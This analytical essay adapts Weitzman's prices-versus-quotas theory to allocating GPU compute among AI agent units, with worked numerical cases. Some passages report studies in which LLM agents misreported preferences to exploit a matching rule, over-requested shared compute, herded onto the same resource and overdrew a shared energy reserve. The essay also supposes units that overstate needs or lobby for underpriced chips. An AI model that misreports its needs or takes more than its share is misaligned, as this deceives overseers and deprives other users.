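A unit that knows the allocator learns from its purchases may distort those too. *Dynamic environmental policy with strategic firms* studies a regulator who updates policy based on the industry's past performance and assumes that firms don't act strategically. Firms that pay a tax cut emissions more than they otherwise would, to get a lower tax later. Firms that trade permits push up the permit price to get more permits. Similarly, a unit that pays for compute could buy too little for a while to bring the price down.

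### Whether AI agents would misreport

The limited evidence on AI agents points the same way. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) had agents rank the partners they wanted and matched them under different rules. One was the Boston mechanism, which fills as many first choices as it can before moving to second choices, so an agent can gain by not naming a popular favourite. Agents that misreported under this rule got partners they preferred, while others did worse. Under another rule, EADA, misreporting often left agents worse off, even in set-ups where a well-chosen lie should have worked. The experiment involved no prices, and the agents had full information about preferences and places, which units competing for compute would rarely have. But it suggests that agents will exploit a rule when they can easily see how to gain from it, as they can when a quota is based on claimed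 needs.

Agents can request too much compute without lying. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a test in which five agents, handling images, text, video, code and voice, share one server. Each agent does its own task better if it requests more compute, but once the total passes a threshold, the server cuts every agent's allocation and they all do worse. Agents aren't charged for requests, so an agent can ask for too much just by reporting what would help its own task.

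### Paying for honest claims

An allocator that uses quotas can pay units to reveal when they need little, as *Regulation with Information Asymmetry* explains for polluters. In case A, suppose a unit gets 36 thousand hours if it reports a busy day and 28 thousand if it reports a slow one. The extra 8 thousand hours are worth 208 thousand credits to the unit on a slow day and 368 thousand on a busy one. If the reward for reporting a slow day is between those two figures, the unit does best by telling the truth, and it gets exactly the ideal amount on both days. The reward is between 26 and 46 credits per hour given up, so the allocator is in effect buying hours back at a price. This requires credits that the unit values, and it works this neatly because the need shock takes only two values.

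Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1980), in *On Imperfect Information and Optimal Pollution Control*, found a more general solution. Each firm pays a charge based on the damage from pollution plus the other firms' reported costs. This gives the firm the same objective as the regulator, so it does best by reporting its own costs truthfully, whatever the others do. In the running example, the allocator would charge a unit the total opportunity cost of its compute, 20q + 0.25q² in case A, instead of a flat price per hour. The unit would then buy 36 thousand hours on a busy day and 28 thousand on a slow one, and its claims would not affect the charge.

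The scheme leaves the government's budget unbalanced, but that hardly matters to an allocator that issues its own credits. A bigger difficulty is that the allocator has to know the opportunity cost curve, or work it out from what all the other units report. Weitzman left such schedules out of his comparison because he assumed that anything more complicated than one price or one quantity would be too burdensome to use.

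Dasgupta and colleagues also thought firms would most likely exaggerate the cost of avoiding pollution if they did not know how the regulator would use their answers. By the same reasoning, a unit asked for a forecast without being told how it will be used would probably overstate its needs, even if the allocator meant to use the forecast to set a price.

### Errors about the opportunity cost

Suppose another project becomes urgent, so every GPU-hour is worth 10 credits more elsewhere than the allocator assumed. In case A, the ideal amount falls to 28 thousand hours. Under either rule the unit still has 32 thousand, a surplus of 4 thousand. If the hours are instead worth 10 credits less elsewhere than assumed, the unit is 4 thousand hours short.

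These errors leave Δ unchanged, but they can change how the two rules compare on surplus. Suppose the opportunity cost in case A shifts up or down by 10 at random, independently of the unit's needs. The average surplus under the price then rises from 0.5 thousand to 2 thousand hours a day, while under the quota it stays at 2 thousand. The price still does better by 18.75 thousand credits a day, because the quota's surplus now comes as 8 thousand hours on one day in four, and large errors do disproportionate harm. The ratio k/b is therefore a reliable guide to surplus only when the allocator is mainly uncertain about the unit's needs.

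If the two kinds of shock are correlated, Δ changes by −c/b, where c is their covariance. In case A, suppose the opportunity cost is always 10 higher than expected when the unit's needs are 10 higher, and 10 lower when they are 10 lower. The two changes cancel out, so the ideal amount is 32 thousand hours every day. The quota is then exactly right, while the price leaves a surplus of 5 thousand hours on busy days and a shortage of 5 thousand on slow ones. Δ falls from 18.75 to −31.25. If the unit is instead busy exactly when others are slack, Δ rises to 68.75. This is why a unit that can run its experiments overnight, when fewer people are using the chips, is a good candidate for a price.

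Weitzman had put this correction in a footnote, but economists were slow to give it much weight. Stavins noted in *Correlated Uncertainty and Policy Instrument Choice* (1996) that for two decades economists had generally treated uncertainty about benefits as irrelevant to the choice between prices and quotas, and argued that correlation can make the usual advice wrong. In a model of carbon dioxide emissions, Berreby, Wang and Wang found that correlated shifts of the two curves mattered as much as the ratio of their slopes (*Prices versus Quantities Revisited*, 2021).

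AI units may be especially likely to want compute at the same time. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), agents repeatedly competed for a resource with limited capacity. They tended to see patterns in the last 5 to 10 rounds, such as expecting the resource to be free because it had been free twice in a row, and then requested it together. Agents with different assigned personalities ended up using similar rules of thumb. The paper suggests that this happens partly because the agents share assumptions and reason alike. It compares them unfavourably with a baseline in which each agent makes requests at random. The agents were guessing when capacity would be free, rather than requesting it because they needed it. But if units built on the same model also plan their work alike, their real needs could peak together, and c would be positive for all of them.

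### Errors about how a unit responds to a price

To set a price, the allocator has to predict how strongly the unit will respond to it. In the model a price cut of 1 credit makes the unit take 1/b thousand more hours. If the response varies independently of the need shock, Weitzman's correction for δ², the variance of the response relative to its average, means that a price beats a quota only when

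b > k(1 + δ²).

Suppose the response is equally likely to be half as strong as expected or one and a half times as strong. Then δ² is 0.25, and in case A b has to exceed 0.625 instead of 0.5. Since b is 2, the price still has a clear advantage. δ² would reach the break-even level of 3 if, for example, the unit ignored the price three times out of four and responded four times as strongly as expected the fourth time. Much less uncertainty is enough to remove the advantage when the slopes are close together. With b at 0.6 and k at 0.5, δ² only has to reach 0.2.

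An allocator that has never charged its agents for compute has little basis for estimating δ². The matching experiment gives some reason to expect δ² to be high at first, since its agents responded well to the incentives under one rule and badly to those under another.

A worse mistake is to get the average slope wrong. Suppose the allocator thinks it is in case A and posts a price of 36, but is in case B. The unit will want 128 thousand GPU-hours instead of 32 thousand. If the organisation could supply them, the loss would be 11,520 thousand credits a day, nine times what the organisation gains from the unit on a normal day. The opposite mistake, posting 84 in case A, leaves the unit with only 8 thousand hours and loses 720 thousand credits a day. A quota of 32 thousand hours avoids both losses because it is the right amount in either case.

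Weitzman thought prices could be a "disastrous choice of instrument" more often than quotas, because either a very large k or a b close to zero is enough to make a price fail badly. The loss from choosing a quota becomes enormous only if b and k are both close to zero and b is larger than k. Compute would then be worth nearly the same wherever it went, and a small change in needs would call for a huge reallocation.

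This argument holds σ² fixed, so it measures the allocator's uncertainty in credits per hour. If the allocator is instead unsure how many hours the unit needs, Δ = s²(b − k)/2 is the better guide, and the loss from a quota can also grow without limit as b rises. In case A, s², the variance of the amount taken at a posted price, is 25. With the same s² and k but a b of 20, closer to that of a job that needs a fixed block of chips, the price's advantage rises from 18.75 thousand to about 244 thousand credits a day. Weitzman's case for quotas as protection against large mistakes is therefore strong for units with many small, similar experiments to run, but weak for a unit that can use only one particular amount of compute if the allocator doesn't know that amount.

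### Allocators who distrust their own estimates

An allocator that is unsure of all these quantities might prefer to plan for the worst. Kang (2026), in *Prices vs. Quantities: Robust Regulation*, studies a regulator who plans this way for a good whose use harms other people. The regulator knows how much people want the good and how much harm it does on average, but not whether the heaviest users do more or less harm per purchase. Even when free to choose any price schedule, this regulator does best to cap the amount people can buy and let them buy as they like below the cap. In the worst case the heaviest users cause all the harm, so only limiting the largest amounts helps. If the regulator knows that heavy users tend to do less harm per purchase, a flat charge equal to the average harm is best.

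An appendix to Kang's paper applies the same reasoning to Weitzman's problem, with a constant benefit from each further cut in pollution. Under Weitzman's formula, the regulator would set a price because the marginal benefit curve is flat. In Kang's model, the regulator sets a quantity unless it knows that cuts tend to be cheap when they do the most good.

For compute, the harm is the work that a unit displaces. An allocator would need to know whether its heaviest users take their extra hours before deadlines, when everyone is short of compute, or at quiet times. The choice between a price and a quota also depends on what the allocator means by planning for the worst. In case A, with an opportunity cost that can be 10 higher or lower and an unknown correlation with the unit's needs, the quota gives the organisation an average gain of 1,280 thousand credits a day whatever the correlation is,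 while the price gives between 1,249 and 1,349 thousand. An allocator that wants the highest guaranteed average will choose the quota. One that wants to stay as close as possible to what full knowledge would achieve will choose the price, which falls short by at most 31 thousand, compared with up to 80 thousand for the quota.

*Robust Procurement* (Mishra, Patil and Pavan, 2026) considers a regulator who has a model of the situation but must satisfy an authority that doesn't trust the model. The regulator oversees a monopoly whose costs are private and whose customers' demand is uncertain. The regulator first finds all the rules with the best worst-case result, then uses the model to choose among them. The best worst-case result is the same for price rules and quantity rules, because in the worst case demand is as low as possible and cost is as high as possible, and the regulator can reach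 the right output for that case by fixing either the price or the quantity.

The designer can expect quantity rules to do better than price rules when the designer wants to set large markups over cost, which reduce what the regulator has to pay low-cost sellers. When demand is very uncertain, price rules do better because sales adjust to actual demand.

Neither condition applies well to compute. An organisation that charges its own units in credits loses nothing if a unit has credits left over, so it has no reason to add a markup. And the sales in Mishra and colleagues' model respond to demand, which the seller doesn't know in advance either. A posted price for compute adjusts use to the unit's needs but not to the opportunity cost.

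The equal guarantee carries over to case A but not to case B. With a quota of 28 thousand hours, the organisation gains at least 980 thousand credits a day in both cases. In case A, a price of 34 guarantees the same amount and yields 75 thousand more than the quota on busy days. In case B, the best single price, 80, guarantees only 900 thousand. Higher demand at a fixed price can only make the regulated monopoly's consumers better off, but it can make an organisation allocating compute worse off. In case B, a busy unit takes so many hours from the others that the organisation may gain less than it would on a slow day.

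## Many units sharing a fixed stock of chips

When an allocator posts one price to many units, their errors partly cancel. One unit takes more than its ideal amount because its work has become urgent, another takes less because its work has slowed, and the total stays close to the plan. Weitzman extended his formula to many producers and found that how much this helps depends on whether they tend to be busy at the same time.

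Suppose 20 units together have the marginal value curve of case B. They share 32 thousand GPU-hours a day, or 1.6 thousand each. Each unit's marginal value falls by 10 credits for every thousand hours it uses. The combined curve is much flatter, because another thousand hours for the group gives each unit only 50 more, which lowers marginal value by half a credit. So b, now the slope of the combined curve, is 0.5, and k is still 2. Each unit has its own need shock of +10 or −10, and ρ is the correlation between any two units' shocks. It is 0 if the shocks are unrelated and 1 if all the units are always busy or slow together.

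At the posted price of 84, a unit takes 1 thousand hours more on its busy days and 1 thousand fewer on its slow ones. This adds σ²/(2b), or 100 thousand credits a day, to the value of the group's work, whatever ρ is. The rest of the organisation loses only from swings in the group's total, which depend on the average of the n shocks. The variance of that average is σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n], so the advantage of the price over fixed quotas is

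Δ = σ²/(2b) − kσ²/(2b²) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

The price is better when

b/k > ρ + (1 − ρ)/n.

With one unit, or with ρ at 1, the right-hand side is 1 and the test is the usual comparison of b with k. In case B, b/k is 0.25. With 20 units and ρ at 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.145, and the price outperforms quotas by 42 thousand credits a day. With ρ at 0.3, the right-hand side is 0.335, and the price falls short of quotas by 34 thousand credits a day. The two rules perform equally well when ρ is about 0.21.

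Adding units cannot offset a high correlation between their needs. At a ρ of 0.3, increasing the number of units from 20 to 2,000 only reduces the price's loss from 34 thousand credits to about 20 thousand. Each of the 20 units passes the slope test on its own, since its marginal value curve has a slope of 10 and k is 2. The price fails for the group only because the units' needs are correlated.

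Weitzman showed that if the units' needs are unrelated, the planner can choose a price or a quota for each unit separately. In his fishery example, he would set a quota for a large lake, where costs are nearly flat, and a price for a small pond, where they curve more sharply. An allocator could similarly cap a unit that has a long backlog of similar experiments and charge one whose returns fall quickly.

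### Whether copies of a model are busy together

Weitzman expected ρ to be "close to unity" when units are much alike and use a similar technology. Copies of one AI model fit that description well. But a need shock is a departure from the allocator's estimate, so a trait that all copies permanently share is not a need shock.

Some of what the copies share is permanent. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times each on 500 software problems. Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5 on the same problems. The models ranked in roughly the same order by token use on the problems that all of them solved and on those that none did. An allocator can therefore learn from experience which models use more compute and adjust its estimates.

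The shared trait becomes a shock when it changes for every copy on the same day. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) reviews evidence that token use depends on the model, the programming language and the scaffold (the software that gives the model its context and runs its tools), but only weakly on how hard experts consider the task. In one case, engineers removed 38.4 percent of the tokens in the output of an agent's tools, and the bill rose by 6.8 percent because the agent took extra turns to look for what was missing. If an organisation made such a change to all its agents, their needs would rise together, when the allocator might well have expected them to fall.

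How people describe tasks to agents can have the same effect. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, ran one model 2,700 times on five coding tasks. Cutting a full specification down to a short description of what the user wants raised spending on all five tasks, by 29.7 percent on average. Spending also differed between repeated runs with the same description, typically by a factor of 1.34, and this spread was about the same at every level of detail. The 29.7 percent increase would affect all units at once if they received their tasks in the same form, while the differences between repeated runs would be independent.

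These two numbers give a rough idea of ρ. Suppose units get full specifications on half the days and short ones on the other half, and the allocator can't predict which. If each unit does one run a day, the shared part accounts for about 16 percent of the variance in the logarithm of its spending, so ρ is about 0.16. If each does ten runs a day, the variation specific to each unit mostly averages out and ρ rises to about 0.66. Large units may therefore have more correlated needs than small ones, and the correlation among 20 large units could easily exceed the break-even value of 0.21.

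The calculation assumes that the units do the same mix of tasks. If they do unrelated work, ρ will be lower, since in Bai and colleagues' tests the problem that used the most tokens took about 7 million more than the one that used the fewest. Token use is also an imperfect measure of need. The runs that used the most tokens on a problem were no more accurate than those that used an intermediate number, and agents in the highest-use runs often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly.

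Copies may also react alike to the same news. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 copies of a GPT model choose repeatedly between two identical roads, each of which got slower as more drivers used it. An even split would have given a 60-minute journey. When a daily message named the previous day's less crowded road, the average journey took 64 minutes. Adding one sentence warning that many drivers might now switch to that road raised the average to 95 minutes. About 96 percent of the agents stayed on the other road, although any of them could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. Groups of 20 people who received the same warning stayed close to an even split.

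The drivers were choosing where to go, not how much to use, and the Claude and Gemini models that Ezaki and colleagues tested did not settle on one road. Still, an allocator that announces that chips will be scarce next week could cause a rush by units that all draw the same conclusion.

Using a variety of models may not prevent this. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026), agents decide whether to try to use a shared resource without knowing its capacity or how many other agents there are. A more diverse mix of models overloaded the resource more when it was scarce, though overload fell almost to zero when it was plentiful.

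An allocator that already charges a price can estimate ρ from its billing records by comparing the variance of total purchases with the sum of the individual units' variances. The ratio of the first to the second is 1 if the units' needs are unrelated. For the 20 units in case B, a posted price does worse than quotas once this ratio exceeds 5.

### When there are no more chips to buy

A group that shares a cluster often can't exceed a fixed total. Suppose two case A units share 64 thousand GPU-hours a day, and nobody else can use those hours. Each unit's marginal value is 100 + θ − 2q, with its own θ. On a day when one is busy and the other slow, the best division might be 37 and 27 thousand hours, where the last hour is worth 36 credits to each. With equal quotas of 32 thousand, the last hour would be worth 46 credits to the busy unit and 26 to the slow one, and the group would lose 50 thousand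 credits that day.

| Needs of the two units | Best division | Loss with equal quotas | Total demand at a posted price of 36 | Clearing price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One busy, one slow | 37 and 27 | 50 | 64 | 36 |
| Both busy | 32 and 32 | 0 | 74 | 46 |
| Both slow | 32 and 32 | 0 | 54 | 26 |

A posted price of 36 allocates hours perfectly when the two units have opposite needs, but when both are slow, they leave 10,000 hours idle. Using those hours would have added 310,000 credits to the value of their work, six times what equal quotas lose on days when they misallocate hours.

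When both units are busy, they want 10 thousand more hours than are available, and the loss depends on which jobs don't run. The loss is zero if each unit gets 32 thousand hours and uses them for its best work. If one unit takes its full 37 thousand hours first, the loss is 50 thousand credits. If the scheduler picks jobs at random from all those submitted, it runs some of the least valuable jobs and turns away some of the best, and the loss is 320 thousand credits.

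A clearing price avoids all these losses. It rises to 46 when both units are busy and falls to 26 when both are slow, so each takes 32 thousand hours. The allocator doesn't need to know either unit's θ. It can raise the price when demand exceeds 64 thousand hours and lower it when chips are idle, as Google's market does automatically.

Like a posted price, a clearing price works only if units lose something by spending credits. If both units got the same budget each morning and it expired at night, they would always spend all of it, and the result would match equal quotas.

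An allocator that can't keep changing the price could post one and ration the chips when demand exceeds supply. Bennett (2022), in *Rationed price controls and “prices versus quantities”*, analyses this policy, in which the amount traded is the smaller of demand and supply. Economists who study posted prices often assume that suppliers must meet all the demand, which a full cluster can't do. Bennett finds that when the supply curve is steeper than the demand curve, the best price to post is below the one at which the expected curves meet, provided that the rationing is efficient. A fixed stock of chips meets the condition on steepness because its supply curve is vertical.

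In the example, the allocator should therefore post a price of 26 instead of 36. The chips are then never idle, and nothing is lost as long as scarce hours go to the jobs that need them most. But the allocator wanted a price because it didn't know which jobs those were. If it splits the chips equally when demand is too high, a price of 26 gives the same result as equal quotas every day. If the scheduler picks jobs at random and the units' needs are unrelated, cutting the price from 36 to 26 raises the average loss from about 158,000 to 323,000 credits a day. Bennett gives an example with inefficient rationing in which the best price is above the expected meeting point.

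Units may nevertheless lobby for a price that is too low. When both are busy and the scheduler picks jobs at random, a price of 36 instead of 46 reduces the value of each unit's work by 160 thousand credits but reduces its charges by 320 thousand. Each unit's score therefore rises by 160 thousand, even though the organisation loses output.

With other demand curves, holding chip prices down makes even the buyers worse off. Bulow and Klemperer (2012), in *Price Controls and Consumer Surplus*, show that this happens when demand has a constant elasticity, meaning that a 1 percent rise in price always reduces demand by the same percentage. Buyers as a group then lose more from goods going to buyers who value them less than they save from the lower price, even if supply is fixed and a lottery allocates the goods at no cost.

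### Quotas that units can resell

The allocator can also reach the best division, the same one a clearing price would produce, by giving each unit a quota of 32 thousand hours and letting units trade. On a day when one is busy and the other slow, the slow unit sells the busy one 5 thousand hours at 36 credits each, for 180 thousand credits. The trade adds 205 thousand credits to the value of the busy unit's work and takes 155 thousand from the slow unit's, so after the payment each is 25 thousand better off. When both are busy or both are slow, another hour is worth the same to each, so they have no reason to trade.

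Weitzman wrote that a planner who knows the total supply of gasoline does better to hand out ration tickets that people can resell at a market price than to set either prices or fixed rations.

Under a clearing price, both units pay credits to the allocator, but under resaleable quotas the slow unit earns credits by giving up hours. It therefore has no reason to hide spare hours or fill them with unimportant jobs. However, even a unit that expects a quiet quarter may exaggerate its needs when the allocator sets the quotas, because it can sell the hours it doesn't use.

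Trading settles how to divide the total but not how large it should be. Weitzman discussed the economist Dales's proposal for a market in pollution rights, with the government fixing the total. He pointed out that such a market in effect merges all the firms into one, so the planner still has to choose whether to control the total by price or by quantity. The table compares the options for the 20 units in case B, in thousands of credits a day gained or lost relative to equal quotas without resale.

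| Correlation of needs (ρ) | Posted price, total free to vary | Fixed total with resale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +80 | +95 |
| 0.1 | +42 | +85.5 |
| 0.3 | −34 | +66.5 |
| 1 | −300 | 0 |

Resale captures the differences between the units without letting their total swing. If their needs move together, the units have less to trade, but resale never makes the result worse than equal quotas in this model. The advantage of a posted price over a fixed total with resale is

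σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n] × (b − k)/(2b²).

This is Weitzman's formula for a single unit, with the variance of the average need shock in place of σ². Correlation between the units' needs now affects only the size of the difference between letting the total vary and fixing it, not which is better. The total should vary if the combined marginal value curve is steeper than the opportunity cost curve, and should stay fixed otherwise. An organisation that can rent any number of chips at a constant price should therefore let the total vary, while one whose extra chips must come from increasingly valuable work elsewhere should fix the total and let the units trade.

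### Chips of different types and in different places

Resale works this well only if an hour that one unit gives up is just as useful to another. Suppose the two case A units run at different sites because their data is stored there. Each site also does other work, and the marginal value of that work rises with slope m as the unit takes more of the site's chips.

When one unit is busy and the other slow, resale still shifts 5 thousand hours to the busy unit, but this also crowds out valuable work at the busy site and frees chips for less valuable work at the slow one. The best amount to shift is 10/(2 + m) thousand hours, which is 5 thousand only if m is zero. Because a quota has the same price at both sites, neither unit accounts for the crowding, and they trade too much. Relative to fixed quotas, trading gains 50 thousand credits if m is 0, gains nothing if m is 2, and loses 50 thousand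 if m is 4. Trading beats fixed quotas only if the units' own marginal value curves are steeper than the local opportunity cost curves, which is a new form of the slope test.

The same problem arises with chips of different types. If new chips do twice as much work per hour as old ones, and units can swap hours one for one, every unit will ask for new chips.

Setting a separate price for each chip type gives a team that could manage with older chips a reason to use them. In Google's market, as Sivan and colleagues describe it, credits are not tied to any chip type or location, but each chip type has its own clearing price. If the market is split too finely, though, a unit may have nobody to trade with.

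Copies of one model may also have trouble spreading out over machines. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari gave nine agents one last chance to each submit a job to one of two servers. Server A could finish six jobs and server B two. The official report still listed A as unavailable, but the agents also saw a record showing that A had recently completed a request. With four of the five models, all or nearly all of the agents chose A, and about six jobs were finished when eight were possible. If the other eight agents all chose A, the ninth was certain to succeed at B but had only a two-in-three chance at A.

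Giving each agent a different number, without any instruction on how to use it, raised the average from 6 completed jobs to 7.25 for GPT-6.1 Sol and from about 5 to 7.25 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, but Claude Haiku 5.5 still sent everything to A. When all nine agents got the same number, Sol averaged only 5.12 completed jobs. Telling the agents how many of them there were did not solve the problem.

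The experiment had no prices, and charging more for A might not have split the agents between A and B. If they all reason alike, they may all stay with A until its price reaches a certain level, then all move to B, which can finish only two jobs. Clearing prices work smoothly when each unit can take a little more or less, or when units value the chips differently. For identical agents with one job each, the allocator may do better to assign the servers itself.

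### Credits and needs

A clearing price gives chips to the units most willing to spend credits, which may be those with the most urgent work or those with the largest budgets. In *Is the price system or rationing more effective in getting a commodity...* (1977), Weitzman compared a clearing price with equal rations for a good in fixed supply, such as basic food or medical care, when buyers have different incomes.

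A buyer in his model demands

x = A − Bλp + ε,

where p is the price, A and B are constants, and ε is the buyer's need relative to the average. The variable λ measures how much the buyer minds spending money. It averages 1 and is lower for the rich. The ideal is for everyone to get the average amount plus ε, which is what they would buy at the clearing price if all incomes were equal. Weitzman measured each system's loss by the average squared distance from this ideal. Equal rations ignore needs, so their loss is V[ε], the variance of needs. The market responds to needs correctly but also to incomes, and its loss is B²p²V[λ], where p is now the clearing price. The advantage of the market is the difference:

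δ = V[ε] − B²p²V[λ].

For compute, a unit's credit budget takes the place of income. If the allocator scores every unit on the value of its work minus the credits it spends, λ is 1 for all of them and the price allocates chips purely by need. But if units get budgets of different sizes and can't get more credits, a credit matters less to a unit that has plenty.

Suppose many case A units average 32 thousand hours each, and their needs are unrelated to their budgets. Here A is 50, B is 0.5, ε is +5 or −5, and the clearing price is 36. Half the units have large budgets and a λ of 0.7, and the other half have small budgets and a λ of 1.3.

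| Unit | Ideal amount (thousand hours) | Amount bought at 36 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Busy, large budget | 37 | 42.4 |
| Slow, large budget | 27 | 32.4 |
| Busy, small budget | 37 | 31.6 |
| Slow, small budget | 27 | 21.6 |

The slow unit with a large budget gets more compute than the busy unit with a small one. The price loses about 29 thousand credits a day per unit and equal rations lose 25 thousand, so in this case the allocator would do better to give every unit 32 thousand hours. If the two values of λ were 0.8 and 1.2, the price would lose only 13 thousand.

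Unequal budgets do more harm when chips are scarce, because a higher clearing price increases the effect of λ. At a price of 36, the market is better than quotas if the standard deviation of λ is below about 0.28. If supply falls to 25,000 hours per unit, the price rises to 50 and this limit falls to 0.2.

No allocator can observe λ directly, but Weitzman rewrote δ in terms of purchases alone. δ equals twice the variance of demand among buyers with the same income, minus the variance among all buyers. An allocator can calculate both variances from its billing records. In the table, the variance is 25 among units with the same budget and about 54 overall, so δ is about −4 and equal rations are better.

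Resale does not remove this problem. Weitzman agreed that both sides gain when people can sell their ration tickets, but he added that the good may not end up with those who need it most. A unit that is short of credits may sell GPU-hours it needs for urgent work.

He also admitted that his measure departs from standard economics, which would let people decide whether they prefer the good or the money. This objection carries less weight inside an organisation, which wants its units to do valuable work and does not care how content they are with their credits. One common argument for price caps does not apply for the same reason. *Price gouging* (2025) shows that a cap can raise total welfare when buyers are much poorer than sellers, because it leaves more money with people who need it, even though the good is allocated less efficiently. That argument depends on caring who has the money, and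 an allocator that can issue credits at will has no such concern about credits.

Unequal budgets can also be deliberate. Google gives its business units different weights, and administrators give teams different amounts of credit, to reflect how much their work matters to the company. Engineering teams can't judge this well themselves, so a larger budget can correct for a team undervaluing its own work. But giving a unit a larger budget only because it needs more compute is a mistake. A busy unit already buys more than a slow one at the same price, and with extra credits it will buy too much.

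## When a unit wants compute for its own sake

Charging for compute lets each unit decide how much to use, so the result depends on the unit's goals. The slope test assumes that a unit stops buying when another GPU-hour would add less to the organisation's work than it costs. Some units may have a private appetite, which is a desire for more compute than their work is worth to the organisation. An agent whose developers reward it for the number of experiments it completes will run experiments of little value, and an agent that works for one user has little reason to care about other users' jobs.

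Instructions alone can produce something like a desire for compute for its own sake. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of four agents that shared a renewable energy reserve, with each agent told to maximise its own operational continuity. GPT, Gemini and Grok models all preserved the reserve when its maximum renewal rate was at least as high as their combined demand, and overdrew it when the rate was lower. The agents paid nothing for what they took, so the experiment doesn't show whether a price would have restrained them.

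### Appetite that the allocator can and can't predict

Suppose a unit values every GPU-hour at 10 credits more than the hour is worth to the organisation. In case A, at a price of 36, it buys until 110 − 2q = 36, which gives it 37 thousand hours, 5 thousand too many. In case B, at a price of 84, it buys 52 thousand hours, 20 thousand too many. The excess is larger in case B because the marginal value curve is flatter.

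An allocator that knows about this appetite can cancel its effect by raising the price by 10 credits, to 46 in case A or 94 in case B. The unit then takes 32 thousand hours again on an average day. It also responds to need shocks exactly as it would without the appetite, so Δ doesn't change.

If many units run on the same model, the allocator may be able to learn how much compute they want on average by watching some of them. Ezaki and colleagues had identical agents choose between two servers and used 11 batches of runs to estimate how often agents in each situation chose each server. Those frequencies were enough to account for the average loss in a batch left out of the estimate. The test concerned choices between servers, but a lasting tendency to take too much compute should be predictable in the same way.

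An appetite that varies unpredictably is a different problem. Let α be the gap between the unit's actual appetite and the appetite the allocator expected. It averages zero, has variance τ² and is unrelated to the need shock θ. Once the allocator has set the price correctly for the average day, the unit takes

q = q̂ + (θ + α)/b,

while the ideal amount is still q̂ + θ/(b + k). The unit therefore misses the ideal by

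kθ/(b(b + k)) + α/b.

The loss is (b + k)/2 times the square of this miss, which averages

k²σ²/(2b²(b + k)) + τ²(b + k)/(2b²).

Appetite has no effect on a fixed amount, so the loss under a quota remains σ²/(2(b + k)). Subtracting one loss from the other gives the advantage of the price:

Δ = [σ²(b − k) − τ²(b + k)]/(2b²).

The price is better than the quota only if σ²(b − k) > τ²(b + k). In case A, this requires 150 > 2.5τ², or τ² < 60. The standard deviation of the appetite must therefore be below about 7.7 credits per hour, compared with 10 for the need shock. In case B, the quota is already better, and an unpredictable appetite increases its advantage.

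Appetite counts for more than need in this formula because it brings no benefit to offset the harm. When a unit buys more because its work has become urgent, the extra compute is useful, and over time this response adds σ²/(2b) to the value of the unit's work. An equal change in appetite moves the unit's purchases just as much without any change in need, which subtracts τ²/(2b) over time. Both kinds of change also harm the other units, by a total of k(σ² + τ²)/(2b²).

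The next table shows case A with an appetite equally likely to be 18 or 2. The allocator expects 10 and posts a price of 46. Here τ² is 64, slightly above the limit. Amounts are in thousands of GPU-hours a day and losses in thousands of credits a day.

| Need shock | Appetite | Ideal amount | Amount taken at 46 credits | Loss under price | Loss under quota of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | 18 | 36 | 41 | 31.25 | 20 |
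| +10 | 2 | 36 | 33 | 11.25 | 20 |
| −10 | 18 | 28 | 31 | 11.25 | 20 |
| −10 | 2 | 28 | 23 | 31.25 | 20 |

The average loss is 21.25 under the price and 20 under the quota. The average surplus, counting only hours above the ideal amount, is 2 thousand hours a day under both. The price leaves a surplus of 5 thousand in the first row and 3 thousand in the third, while the quota leaves 4 thousand in each of the last two rows.

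The timing of the appetite also matters. A unit that looks for something to do whenever its real work runs out has its strongest appetite on slow days. It would lose only 11.25 a day under the price, which would then beat the quota comfortably. This is because a unit overreacts to its own needs at a fixed price, and an appetite that rises when those needs fall dampens the reaction. A unit that panics and takes all the compute it can before a deadline would lose 31.25 a day.

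If the organisation can rent any number of chips at a steady price, k is zero and a posted price beats a quota if τ² is less than σ². No other value of k gives a higher limit on τ². The same limit applies to a fixed total with a clearing price or resale, as long as needs and appetites are unrelated across units, because the total is fixed and only its division among the units can be wrong. For two case A units that share 64 thousand hours, with the appetites in the table, a clearing price loses 16 thousand credits a day and equal quotas lose 25 thousand. A market inside a fixed total can therefore be worth having when a posted price isn't.

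Measuring τ² is hard because the variance of a unit's purchases in billing records is (σ² + τ²)/b², which combines variation in need with variation in appetite. For the same reason, purchases are weaker evidence against a false claim than they would be if the unit wanted compute only for its work. When b is 2 and a unit buys 31 thousand hours at 38 credits, its first hour may be worth 100 to the organisation, or it may be worth 90, with the unit's appetite adding the other 10. To tell these apart, the allocator has to look at what the work achieved. It could, for example, give randomly chosen units extra hours and measure how much more they accomplish.

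### Units that ignore charges

A unit that wants compute only for its work can also take too much if it cares too little about spending credits. Where λ is again the weight it puts on credits, it buys compute until the marginal value equals λ times the price. Doubling the price from 36 to 72 solves the problem in case A if λ is one half and the allocator knows this, but no price solves it if λ is zero, because the unit then ignores the price.

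A unit may ignore the price of compute if the allocator refills its credits whenever it asks, or if nothing in its training or instructions makes spending matter. In case A, such a unit takes 50 thousand GPU-hours on an average day. The last hour it takes is worth nothing to its own work but would be worth 45 credits elsewhere. The organisation loses about 406 thousand credits a day, compared with 20 thousand under a quota. In case B, the unit would want 200 thousand GPU-hours.

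In case A, the price does better than the quota by 18.75 thousand credits on a normal day, but worse by about 386 thousand on a day when the unit ignores the charge. The quota is therefore better if the unit ignores the charge more often than about one day in 22.

Developers have begun to make agents more aware of the resources they use. *Budget Tracker*, a module from *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), shows an agent at every step how much of its budget for each tool it has used and how much is left, so that it can adapt without further training. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) gives agents a token budget that covers both their reasoning and the code they write. Before each step, the agent must state how many tokens the step will take, and afterwards it is told how many it used.

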